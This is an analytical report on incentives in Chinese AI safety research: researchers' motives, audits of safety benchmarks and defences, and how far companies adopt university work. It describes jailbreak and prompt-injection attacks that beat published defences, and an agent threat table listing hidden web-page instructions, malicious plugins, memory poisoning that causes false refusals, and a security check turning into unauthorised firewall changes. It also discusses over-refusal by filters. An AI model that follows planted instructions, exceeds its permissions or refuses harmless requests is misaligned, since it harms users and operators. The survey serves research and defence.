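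Pei and He (2025) interviewed more than a dozen young scholars in the humanities and social sciences for *China Youth Daily*. One of them, a journalism lecturer they call Wang Qing, received two contracts when she was hired in 2020. One was the ordinary contract on the university's website, and the other set out her personal targets, including three papers in core journals within three years. Early in 2025 she sent eight papers to core journals, and by June all eight had been rejected. Her case shows a weakness in using published rules as evidence, because the target someone must meet to keep a job may appear only in a private contract. Her difficulty in finding a journal is less relevant to computing, where a safety researcher can choose among many highly graded conferences.

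Surveys reach more people, but their questions are less precise. *Most Chinese scientists write academic papers to get promoted, survey finds* (Zuo) reports an older poll by CAST, the national scientists' federation, in which more than 93% of scientists gave promotion as a reason for writing papers. In *Motivation or involution*, Wei, Xu and Affa (2026) surveyed 300 teachers under 40 at nine universities in Zhenjiang, Jiangsu province. Most gave "title evaluation", meaning promotion to a higher academic rank, as their main reason for doing research. Improving their professional competence came second, and fewer chose personal interest. This was a convenience sample from a single city, and most of the known safety groups are elsewhere, in Beijing and Shanghai.

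A survey question can also fail to separate career motives from scientific interest. In *Linguistic challenges of writing papers in English for scholarly publication*, 85 of 87 university teachers and researchers in science and engineering agreed that publishing in English was very important for their "career or academic pursuit". A professor who cared only about promotion could agree with that, as could one who cared only about science. *Entangled in Time* found that more than 70% of 1,008 young university teachers across China were highly anxious about time, but this doesn't show how they choose their research subjects. Nobody appears to have published a survey of this kind on Chinese computer scientists alone.

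Staff records can be used to check what researchers say about themselves. In *Shifting dual promotion pressures and research trade-offs among tenure-track STEM faculty*, Gao and Luo (2026) used personnel and output data on untenured scientists and engineers at one leading Chinese university. In the first three years of a six-year probation, the main pressure was to meet the university's minimum requirements. This pressure increased the number of national grants they won but drew effort away from papers and patents. Later, competition with colleagues became more important and increased the number of papers they published in indexed journals. Citations were highest under moderate pressure of either kind.

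These results complicate the claim that academic rewards favour publishable methods over usable ones. Early in a contract, researchers seem to put seeking grants ahead of both papers and patents, and they prioritise papers only later. However, patents are a poor measure of whether companies use the research, and the data come from one university and cover journals better than conferences.

Researchers in China have also reported that deadlines affect which projects scholars choose. *The tenure track employment system in colleges and universities in China*, a review of Chinese-language research, cites a study reporting that young scholars on tenure-track contracts prefer output that assessors can count and give up topics that need more time, however important. This finding is closer to the claim about methods than anything in the general surveys.

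Zou (2025), in *'Up-or-out' rule ebbs at universities*, reports that a growing number of universities tell applicants they will not apply the up-or-out rule to new staff. The Ocean University of China, for example, promised this to "high-level talent" whom it would appoint as professors. Such people are usually past the career stage at which an up-or-out deadline most affects their work, so the change may do little for new assistant professors.

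This testimony has limits. Surveys of serving staff leave out those who missed their deadline and left. Respondents may also give the answer that seems safest, as Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, warn about their own poll of Chinese students, which was anonymous but collected WeChat IDs to pay participants. For a safety researcher, the safest answer depends on who is asking. Worry about AI would suit a foreign interviewer, and national need would suit a grant reviewer. Hardly anyone would volunteer that the topic was good for promotion.

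### The reasons safety researchers give

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was writing about very capable AI long before the topic was popular. In a 2015 article described by Logogram, he argued that nothing fundamental prevented machines from surpassing the human brain. He was hopeful about the result but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) and possible countermeasures. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

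Huang's record is good evidence that he has long been interested in safety, but his interest may not have led to much safety research. He chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute that has not been a major producer of such work, according to Logogram. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, began speaking publicly about safety more recently, but his laboratory is one of the largest producers of safety papers in China. In these two cases, at least, how early a leader voiced concern is a poor guide to how much safety research followed.

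Zhang Bo of Tsinghua helped found one of China's first AI research groups in 1978. He has long argued that deep-learning systems are fragile and hard to control or explain. In a 2022 speech he said that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. A scientist of his standing has no promotion deadline to meet, but he has a commercial reason to stress the dangers because he is also chief scientist at RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems. That gives him an incentive to favour products over papers, the opposite of what one would expect if the claim about methods were true.

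Andrew Yao, also at Tsinghua, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews for their study of China's AI safety association, and judged that the experts the association promotes appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. This outside judgement is useful because it doesn't rest on a single speech, but it covers prominent policy advisers rather than typical authors of safety papers.

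Logogram suggests a sensible way to weigh such statements: the more recent and less substantial a scientist's engagement, the more likely it is to be for show. Huang's and Zhang's engagement is not recent, which counts in their favour. But neither man's reasons can be assumed to apply to Yang Yaodong at Peking University or Huang Minlie at Tsinghua, who run research groups, still less to the doctoral students who do most of the experiments.

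In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, of whom 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race and 64% disagreed. Respondents ranked AI last among the listed possible causes of human extinction. Fear of extinction is therefore unlikely to be drawing large numbers of elite students into safety research. It could still explain a field this small, because 17% of the sample is about 178 people at just two universities. The survey covered students in general and did not ask about their research.

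### Telling the explanations apart

Concern about AI is the hardest motive to separate from ambition, because early in a career the two lead to the same behaviour. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from a careers charity, advises people who want to reduce the risks of AI to publish at top conferences and study at elite graduate schools before seeking a post at a Chinese university laboratory. Someone who followed this advice out of concern would have much the same CV as someone who wanted only a professorship. But the concerned researcher should be more likely to do work that earns no credit, such as keeping an old benchmark up to date or privately warning a company about a flaw, and to stay with the subject when rewards fall.

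State attention to *anquan* may influence professors through academic incentives or separately from them. If officials fund their priorities through grants, a professor who follows the grants is responding to a career reward. But a professor may also help regulators because they ask, or because the work seems useful to the country. Singer and colleagues say the government's early priority was "content security", and its 2023 rules on generative AI required companies to conduct safety assessments aimed mainly at politically sensitive output. If those rules drove the research, tests of political content should have multiplied after 2023 while work on biological weapons or loss of control lagged. Concordia AI's database contains both kinds of work, so researchers could compare them by date. To separate public service from career reward, they could look at who helps draft technical standards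 at universities that give no credit for it.

Foreign researchers have influenced what some Chinese scientists say. Zhou proposed that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, along a 45-degree line on a graph. According to Logogram, he did so soon after METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published a similar graph. Chinese academics also signed international statements on AI risk in 2023, and Singer and colleagues think this helped make the subject respectable in China. A wish to impress foreigners is a less convincing motive for the speeches Logogram collected, because most were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences.

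Research papers need a different test, because leading computing conferences publish in English whatever the author's motive. The NeurIPS dispute may provide one. CAST stopped automatically recognising papers from the 2026 conference. If a safety researcher planned to apply for CAST projects and still chose NeurIPS over an equally prestigious conference, they probably wanted to reach its readers, provided their university gave the same credit for both.

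If a shortage of computing power pushed academics into safety because its experiments are cheap, they should have moved just as readily into other cheap research on chatbots, such as testing how well chatbots solve arithmetic problems or translate poetry. Groups that later obtained more computing power should also have drifted away from safety. Concordia AI's 2024 data fit this explanation only partly, because much of the alignment work involves training models, which usually costs more than sending prompts to someone else's. The explanation remains plausible, though, because a university can train a small model at modest cost.

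These motives can also combine. A student might choose a supervisor because of a grant, pick jailbreaks because they take few resources to study, and become worried about AI only after seeing how easily the attacks work. If asked years later why they went into safety research, the student might honestly say it was because they were worried about AI.

### Papers and money in order

Researchers are less likely to misremember dates than motives. Four dates are especially useful for any research group: when it established its earlier specialism, when it released its first safety paper, when it won its first safety grant, and when its leader won a talent title. CVs, group websites and the acknowledgements in papers usually contain these dates.

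| Order of events | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Safety papers before any safety grant | Money did not draw the group in, though it may have kept the group there |
| Safety grant before any safety paper | Money may have drawn the group in |
| Talent title before any safety paper | Earlier work won the title, which may have given the leader freedom to change subject |
| Safety papers before a talent title | The leader may have hoped that safety work would help to win it |

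Acknowledgements can mislead about whether funding came before a group's interest in safety. A paper on unsafe chatbot replies may list an NSFC grant awarded for general dialogue research. Counting that as a safety grant would suggest that the money came first, when the group had changed direction on its own. The application date matters too, because a group that wrote a safety proposal was already interested months before the money arrived.

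A group's earlier specialism shows how far its research had to shift. A reader of Logogram searched a Georgetown University map of scientific papers for clusters of AI safety research in which Chinese institutions had a share of more than 10%, and found only eight. Their subjects included inputs that fool AI systems, hidden triggers, and safe reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error while limiting dangerous actions. A group from one of these areas could switch to chatbots with little effort, so a small reward might be enough to persuade it, whereas a group that had worked on image compression would need a stronger reason.

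Three groups would make a good first comparison: Yang Yaodong's at Peking University, Huang Minlie's at Tsinghua and one at Fudan. The test is incomplete because the full set of four dates has yet to be established for all three. Two can be dated roughly. Concordia AI's spring 2024 report included both Yang's work on correcting a strong model with a weaker one and the Fudan research on making models forget harmful material. Projects under the NSFC's first call to name alignment began only that March, and research ready to release by about May had very probably started earlier. This call is therefore unlikely to have drawn either group into safety, but an ordinary grant could have done so, and the timing of any talent titles is a separate matter. Huang's group can't be included even in this rough comparison without a date for its first safety paper.

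For the field as a whole, it is clearer that safety research came before the NSFC's alignment grants. Concordia AI had already identified 13 key groups by October 2023, three months before the NSFC took applications under its first alignment call. The six projects it funded were too new to account for much of the sharp rise in output by May 2024. In August 2024, Corvino and Li wrote that the state had yet to make major investments in safety research through NSFC grants.

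This is fairly strong evidence that the special calls did not start the growth in safety research, but much weaker evidence against career incentives in general. Researchers could have won ordinary grants for safety before 2024, or expected that official interest would soon bring money. An A-class paper was also a reward in itself, and the CCF list long predates these calls. The order of events is also weak evidence about why later groups entered the field. Most of the growth in output came after the NSFC had advertised the first grants, and some of the newcomers may have been seeking grants or copying colleagues who had done well from the subject.

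### The survey that is missing

No published survey appears to have asked Chinese safety researchers why they chose their topic. A useful one would include first authors as well as professors, people who have left the field, and AI researchers of similar rank who never entered it. It could ask:

1. What were you working on before your first safety project, and in which month did that project begin?
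2. What else could you have worked on at the time, and where did you expect to publish it?
3. Had you, or your supervisor, already applied for a grant that named safety?
4. How likely do you think it is that AI will cause a catastrophe, and did you think so before you started?
5. Who first suggested the project: you, a supervisor, a company, an official or a foreign colleague?
6. If safety papers no longer counted towards promotion, which of your current projects would you keep?

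Researchers might answer more candidly if they were asked to choose between hypothetical projects than if they were asked directly about their motives. Each pair of projects could differ in subject, length, computing cost, chance of an A-class paper and usefulness to a company. If researchers still preferred safety when everything else was equal, the topic itself would be attracting them. Career rewards would be the more likely reason if they chose safety only when it offered a better chance of publication.

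A list experiment could protect researchers who chose safety to help their promotion. Half the respondents would see four ordinary reasons for choosing a topic and say only how many applied to them. The other half would see the same four plus "it would help my promotion". If the first half averaged 2.1 reasons and the second 2.6, that would mean promotion had influenced about 50% of respondents, though nobody would know which ones.

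The small size of the field would limit the precision of this method. If each of the 28 key groups supplied ten respondents, 140 people would receive each version of the list. Assuming a standard deviation of about one in the number of reasons people chose, the margin of error would be roughly 23 percentage points, so an estimate of 50% would be consistent with anything from 27% to 73%. Such a result would rule out promotion having influenced nobody, but would not show whether it influenced most of the field.

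## Whether published benchmarks and defences hold up when re-tested

The claim that academic rewards favour publishable methods over safety practice holds only if the papers that earn credit differ from what a company could use. Since 2024 researchers have re-tested many published safety benchmarks and defences, with mostly unfavourable results, though few of these audits focus on Chinese work.

### What a paper needs and what a company needs

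Some safety results are easy to turn into a paper. A research group can collect a new set of harmful requests, send them to a dozen openly available models and rank the models by how many they refuse. A group that invents an attack or a defence can report a single attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a model misbehave. Such experiments are short, don't require any company's permission and give reviewers a number to compare with earlier papers.

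A company that runs a chatbot has different needs. The right-hand column below is partly inference, because companies publish little about how they choose their safety tools.

| Matter | Often enough for a paper | What a company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | A good score on a fixed set | Protection across its real users, languages and products |
| Ordinary requests | A brief check, or none | Very few false refusals |
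| Cost and delay | An experiment the group can afford | A check on every message without a noticeable wait |
| Upkeep | Code that works at publication | Repairs whenever the model or the attacks change |
| Timing | Results on models already released | Results before release |

A defence can look successful in a paper that truthfully reports how many harmful requests it catches, yet refuse far more ordinary requests than harmful ones. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary ones. If a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful, the filter stops 9,500 harmful requests and refuses about 200,000 ordinary ones, or about 21 for each harmful request stopped.

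A leaderboard that measures only accuracy would also undervalue a faster safety filter. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions of Alibaba's filter. One reads a chatbot's whole answer before judging it. The other judges the answer while the chatbot is still writing, which makes it slightly less accurate but lets it work under strict time limits.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

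Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) largely started the modern argument about safety benchmarks with *Safetywashing*, which examined how far safety scores simply track a model's general ability. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single ability score. They set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then calculated how well each benchmark's ranking of the models agreed with their ranking by ability. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation and −100% means the reverse order.

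| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

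For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA work much like additional tests of ability. The last two rows are more worrying for a company, because they suggest more capable models may be worse in some respects.

A safety score can rise without any safety work. Suppose a developer trains a small model and a large one in the same way, then gives both a four-option multiple-choice test on common misconceptions. A model that knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average.

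- The small model knows 40% of the answers and gets a quarter of the other 60% by luck, so it scores 55%.
- The large model has learned more facts and knows 80% of the answers, so it scores 85%.

The "safety" score has risen by 30 points, yet both models might comply equally often with requests for a poison recipe. To find out what safety training adds, the developer would have to train a second large model that includes it. If that model scored 87%, the safety training would have added two points.

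The correlations could arise because rich developers both build more capable models and do more safety work. Ren and colleagues partly answer this objection by also testing base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots and usually includes most of the safety work. Among these models, TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of about 70% with ability.

The finding undermines comparisons between different models, such as those on a leaderboard or in a company's launch announcement. It affects academic papers less, because a professor who proposes a new training method usually compares the same model before and after, which holds most of its general ability constant. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind, a company laboratory, for presenting part of a bias benchmark called BBQ as a safety measure when BBQ's creators had included that part only for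 comparison.

### The audits of 2025 and 2026

A larger audit, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Two benchmarks that both measure refusal should rank the models in a similar order. But for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were often close to zero or negative, so a model's rank on one benchmark did little to predict its rank on another. Rankings from tests of reasoning or knowledge agreed much better.

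Benchmarks with the same answer format, such as multiple choice, tended to rank models alike, and this effect was about twice as strong as the effect of testing the same concept. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also found that a single model's measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. An academic can reasonably choose multiple choice because it is easy to mark, but a company's customers write free-form prompts.

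Desai and colleagues also found that models with better scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. A research group that reports only refusals will therefore tend to rank over-cautious models too highly. However, weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is badly made, because "bias" or "refusal" may be several different things.

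There is good evidence that HarmBench, a widely used American test of whether models comply with harmful requests, measures more than one tendency to refuse. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, studied the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. If models had a single tendency to refuse, one number per model should predict the results well, but three numbers did clearly better. These covered direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. About a quarter of the items concern copyright, so a company worried about chemical weapons learns rather little from the overall score.

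Stewart and colleagues wanted to study three other refusal tests, but almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. Such tests can no longer distinguish between leading models.

Automated judges add more uncertainty. Most research groups use a second AI model to decide whether an attack worked, because human experts are slow and expensive. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six of these judges and found that they apply different definitions of success. An attack can therefore look stronger or weaker depending on the judge its inventors chose.

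Wider reviews found faults in papers that had passed peer review at leading conferences. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language model benchmarks, not only safety ones. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and urged their makers to borrow from established risk management, including better estimates of probability. A committee that counts A-class papers gives a benchmark the same credit whether or not it reports a margin of error.

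*BenchMarker* (2026) found that 47% of TruthfulQA's questions were available online, so they could have been in models' training data. But removing such questions from the 12 benchmarks it audited did not change how the models ranked.

The audit most relevant to usefulness, *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the code ran for 31 safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers spent more than 220 hours on the testing. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes. Another 29% needed repairs first, often because a software library had changed or the code pointed to a folder that existed only on its author's computer. A company's engineers could fix such problems in an afternoon, but they might reasonably suspect that the benchmark had other faults.

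Chu and colleagues also found that benchmarks by prominent authors gathered citations much faster. Benchmarks with working code also gathered citations much faster than those that released no code, but tidy, maintainable code made no detectable difference. This fits the claim about methods well, since long-term users would value maintainable code, yet it brings no visible academic reward.

Two of their other results fit it less well. Teams that built benchmarks updated their code more often than researchers who published other kinds of safety paper, so they don't wholly neglect upkeep. Benchmarks may be quick to publish, but they did not gather citations significantly faster than those other papers, so they don't seem to be an unusually good way to become well known.

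### How far published defences fell short

The most dramatic re-test results are for defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The attack success rates first reported for most of these defences were near zero. In the re-test, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

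Nasr and colleagues chose the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, not at random, so the results don't show that 90% of all defences fail. They also assumed a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. A defence that fails against that attacker may still stop a casual one, and a company might pay for that. But the company would need to know which kind of protection it was buying, and the original papers gave the wrong impression.

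A smaller re-examination, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), similarly concluded that the tests behind several published defences were too weak to support the claims made for them. Scoring can also mislead. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that one safety filter showed a significant benefit in three of four comparisons or in none, depending only on which text the filter was allowed to read during scoring.

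Career incentives could easily produce such results. The inventor of a defence usually also chooses the test, and a weak test makes the results easier to publish. But a demanding test takes skill and computing power that a small university group may lack, so an honest researcher could also end up using a weak one. The re-tests don't show which explanation is right.

Some researchers do measure what a company would want to know. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares defences by how many attacks they stop, how useful the model remains, and how much memory they need. Earlier comparisons had found no defence that was best in every situation, so information about these trade-offs is more useful to an engineer than another record score.

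### SafetyBench, BeaverTails and PACEbench

Two of the best-known Chinese safety datasets date from 2023, before the NSFC advertised its first grants for alignment. SafetyBench, from Tsinghua University, has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English on seven subjects, including illegal activities, mental health and privacy. According to *SafetyBench* (2023), some questions came from existing datasets and safety-related exams, others were written with ChatGPT, and people checked all of them.

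Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, was still using the test two years later. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports scores of 89.9 for Zhipu's own model, 90.5 for its Chinese rival Kimi-K2, and 89.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These differences are too small to mean much. If we treat the 11,435 questions as a random sample and the models' results as independent, two equally good models scoring near 90% could easily differ by up to about 0.8 points by chance.

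A more basic weakness is that SafetyBench tests only what a model knows about safety. A model can correctly pick "call a doctor" from a list of options and still give dangerous medical advice in a long conversation. Scores on multiple-choice tests like this are also the most likely to rise with a model's general ability, as in the worked example, though Ren and colleagues did not report a figure for SafetyBench.

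Chinese researchers have made similar criticisms themselves. *SC-Safety* (2023) argued that existing tests left out realistic conversations with several turns, though its own benchmark, SuperCLUE-Safety, later became outdated. *JailBench* (2025) argues that SafetyBench and similar tests are poor at revealing deeper weaknesses as models get better at refusing obvious requests. Both papers introduced a new benchmark under another name, which is the usual response to a flawed one. Researchers who want to publish a new benchmark have to explain why the old ones are inadequate, though these criticisms may well be correct.

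**BeaverTails**, from Peking University, is mainly a dataset for training models. Its larger version has about 334,000 annotations of question-answer pairs. Paid workers marked each pair as safe or unsafe across 14 kinds of harm, and separately judged which of two answers was more helpful and which was less harmful. Separating these two judgements lets a developer see when a safer answer has become useless.

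The labels are uncertain despite the dataset's size. According to *BeaverTails* (2023), the workers agreed on whether an answer was safe about 82% of the time, and on which of two answers was less harmful only 61% of the time. Random guessing would produce about 50% agreement on both. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that BeaverTails can count a dangerous question as safe if the answer refuses it, whereas many content filters flag the question itself. Of the conversations labelled harmless, a classifier in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) rated 19% as unhelpful.

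BeaverTails is still widely used despite these problems. Alibaba scored Qwen3Guard on it in 2025. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) used it to train and test StreamGuard, another filter that works while a chatbot is writing. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) also used it, but first relabelled the data to fit a different definition of harm. A company would probably also treat BeaverTails as useful raw material rather than a finished test.

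PACEbench, which Shanghai Jiao Tong University helped to build, is closer to what a company needs before releasing a model. PACEbench argues that existing tests of hacking ability are often too easy or artificial, according to AI Safety in China. It uses networks with several computers, uncertain targets and real defensive software. The seven leading models tested managed some simple tasks, did much worse on complex networks and never got past the defensive software. PACEbench shows that a benchmark can be both publishable and fairly realistic.

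### What fixed tests are still good for

Benchmarks and attack papers are still useful, because a developer learns something important when its model fails a simple, fixed test, even though a pass would prove little. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, applied this reasoning in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which set a minimum standard based on jailbreaks that anyone can easily find. Several leading models failed to meet it, in areas that developers had worked hardest to protect.

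Old tests also keep some of their value, since a benchmark that every leading model passes may still catch problems in a small model meant for a phone or a toy. The gap between published tests and real use is partly one that all tests share. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that some faults appear only when people use a system, so a company's own tests before release also have limits.

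Basic research can also take years to become useful. Nobody designing BeaverTails in 2023 could have had Qwen3Guard in mind, and work that looks impractical now may also prove useful later. This is a fair reply to the claim about methods, but it is hard to test because it applies to any paper that nobody has used yet.

### Whether Chinese work is worse

The benchmarks in which these audits found the most serious faults, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and HarmBench, all came from Western researchers. Defences were also failing before chatbots. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had regularly broken published defences for image classifiers, including some from top conferences. CAICT found that Chinese and foreign safety tests use similar methods, which suggests that they also have similar weaknesses.

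Chu and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They found no significant difference between regions in the quality of benchmark code or in how quickly the benchmark papers gathered citations. With only 31 benchmarks spread over several regions, they could have detected only a large difference, so this is weak evidence that Chinese work is as good as work from elsewhere.

According to *CSSBench* (2026), most Chinese benchmarks ignore false refusals and use plainly worded requests, which could make models look safer than they are. The paper introduces a benchmark that covers both false refusals and disguised wording, so its creators had the usual incentive to criticise earlier ones. Another benchmark paper, *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), describes several Chinese tests that already include disguised wording, such as characters replaced by others that sound the same. The criticism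 therefore seems fairer about false refusals than about wording.

The main faults are common to the whole field, so Chinese rules for promotion and grants cannot be their only cause. Those rules could still make the faults worse in China, or be the local form of a pressure that academics feel everywhere. *EvalSafetyGap* summarises a review for the European Commission that listed misaligned incentives among nine general problems with AI benchmarks, without singling out China.

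The faults do not seem to be peculiar to universities either. Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks with an author from a company had no better code than the rest. If academic careers were the main reason for careless code, one would expect company researchers to do better. They may not, perhaps because they also want to publish at good conferences, or because good benchmarks are hard to build.

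## Whether companies adopt university safety work

Chinese companies use some university safety benchmarks despite their faults. For example, Zhipu uses SafetyBench and Alibaba uses BeaverTails. There is much less evidence that university research has changed how companies train their models or decide when to release them.

### Four degrees of adoption

"Adoption" could mean anything from a shared byline to a binding company rule, so it helps to separate four degrees:

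- **Joint authorship:** Company staff help to write the paper.
- **Reported tests:** A company tests its models with a university benchmark, and someone says so publicly.
- **Training or a product:** A company trains a model with a university method, or builds the method into something its customers use.
- **A written safety procedure:** A company's own rules say when staff must use the method, for example before each release.

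A company can put its name on a paper and never run the code, so joint authorship alone doesn't show adoption. A score in a launch report shows use, but one engineer may have produced it in an afternoon. A written procedure would be the strongest evidence, because it binds people who had no part in the original research.

The source of a claim that a company uses university safety work also matters. Academics benefit from making the claim, companies benefit from looking careful, and outsiders can rarely check it.

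### S-Eval and its unnamed user

The clearest claim of routine use comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *S-Eval*. Seven of the 12 authors were at Zhejiang University and five at Alibaba. They built a system that writes and marks its own safety tests:

1. They defined 102 risks in eight groups, drawing on several countries' policies and on companies' content rules.
2. They retrained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write a harmful request when given the definition of a risk, and to disguise requests with any of ten kinds of jailbreak.
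3. They threw out plain requests that were near-duplicates, or that existing models almost always answered safely.
4. They trained a second Qwen model to judge whether an answer was safe and to explain why.

This produced 20,000 plain requests, half in Chinese and half in English, and 200,000 disguised ones. An ordinary chatbot would have done this much less well than the specially trained model. GPT-4 refused 80% of the instructions to write test requests about crime and illegal activities, and only 12% of the instructions led to a usable request, compared with 83% for S-Eval's model.

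The design suits a company better than a fixed test does. When a new risk appears, staff can add a definition and generate new requests, or have the system reword old requests that models have learned to refuse. The automatic judge also reduces the need for human markers. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe answers, was 92% in Chinese and 88% in English, compared with 78% and 72% for GPT-4 Turbo. But all the answers in that comparison came from one small Qwen model, so the judge might do worse on another company's chatbot.

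Yuan and colleagues state in their abstract that an "industrial partner", which they do not name there, had deployed S-Eval to test several models serving millions of users. Alibaba is the most likely candidate because five of the paper's authors are from the company, but the partner could be another firm. On the scale above, this counts as use in a company's testing, as reported by people with a stake in the project.

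S-Eval does not fit well with the claim that academic rewards favour publishable methods over usable ones, because the project seems to have produced both a paper and a working tool. In the earlier assistant professor example, the company had an even chance of forbidding publication. Here the abstract omits the partner's name, but the method and benchmark are public. Such compromises may be common, or S-Eval may be visible only because this company agreed to one, since a similar project kept secret would leave no paper to find.

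### What Huawei and Zhejiang University trained

Company involvement was greater in DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's open model R1 modified by Zhejiang University and Huawei. *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the instructions published with the model, describes four steps. The partners wrote Chinese and English training examples based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values", with worked reasoning about safety and a safe reply. They then trained R1 on such examples, refined its behaviour through reinforcement learning, and tested its safety and general ability.

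The published test results are very uneven. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the model blocked nearly 100% of 14 common kinds of threat but only a little over 40% of jailbreaks. More than half of the jailbreaks still worked, so someone who had read a few papers on them would have a good chance of getting forbidden material. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, found that Huawei had claimed on its WeChat account near-total success in preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics, so the model was strongest at something Chinese regulators require.

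Huawei used 1,000 of its Ascend chips for the training. Most university groups could not afford that much computing power, so such a partnership is attractive whatever a promotion committee thinks of it. Huawei also had a reason to take part, since training a very large model on Ascend chips is good advertising for the chips.

The case reaches the third degree because a large company trained a full-sized model with a method it had developed with a university. There is no sign that it went further. Zhejiang University and Huawei explain how to run the model on at least eight Huawei servers, and anyone can download it, but they mention no service or customer that uses it. DeepSeek had no apparent part in the project, although its name appears in the model's name.

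The name "DeepSeek-R1-Safe" is also ambiguous, because a team at the telecoms company China Unicom had already used it for a safety-trained version of R1, described in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). The team also retrained six smaller models that DeepSeek had derived from R1. Anyone who searches for users of "DeepSeek-R1-Safe" could easily mistake a user of Unicom's model for a user of Zhejiang University's. Unicom's work suggests that a big company can do this kind of training itself.

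### Joint work on AI agents

Universities and companies worked together quickly in early 2026, when OpenClaw became popular in China. OpenClaw is an AI agent that takes instructions through messaging apps and can run commands on a computer, remember earlier sessions and install plugins written by strangers.

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted OpenClaw's dangers by the stage at which they arise. Ten of its 18 authors were at Tsinghua, seven were at Ant Group (the company behind the payment service Alipay), and one was at both.

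| Stage | What happens | Example of an attack or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | The agent loads its settings and plugins | A malicious plugin takes the place of a genuine one |
| Input | It reads messages, files and web pages | A web page contains hidden instructions that the agent follows |
| Inference | It reasons, using its stored memory | An attacker plants a false rule that makes it refuse harmless requests in later sessions |
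| Decision | It chooses tools and plans its steps | A request for a security check turns into unauthorised changes to the firewall |
| Execution | It carries out commands | Commands that look harmless one by one combine to exhaust the computer's resources |

Deng and colleagues argue that most existing defences protect only one of these stages, so an attack that spans several can get past them. This matters in practice to a company because it has to protect the whole system, while a paper can reasonably address a single defence and leave the rest to others.

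Ant and Tsinghua also released ClawAegis, free software meant to protect OpenClaw throughout these stages, according to AntTech's *How ClawAegis Secures OpenClaw AI Agents with a Native Immunity System*. Others can install and change it, which makes it more useful than a paper alone. Neither the release nor the joint paper is evidence that Ant uses ClawAegis to protect its own agents, so the documented degree of adoption is still joint authorship.

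Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing universities worked with CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, to disclose a vulnerability in OpenClaw and supply a patch, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. If OpenClaw's maintainers accepted the patch, it would count as university work used in a product, and everyone who updated the software would have benefited, including customers of Chinese cloud providers that host it. The newsletter's brief mention of the patch does not include whether the maintainers accepted it.

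Methods may also reach companies through hiring. The two papers with Alibaba and Ant staff both list a Jialuo Chen, at Zhejiang University in S-Eval (2024) and at Ant in the OpenClaw paper (2026). If this is the same person, Ant may have gained some of Zhejiang's expertise by hiring them. No safety report would record that as adoption, though hiring may be how companies get most of the university work they use.

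### Companies with university roots

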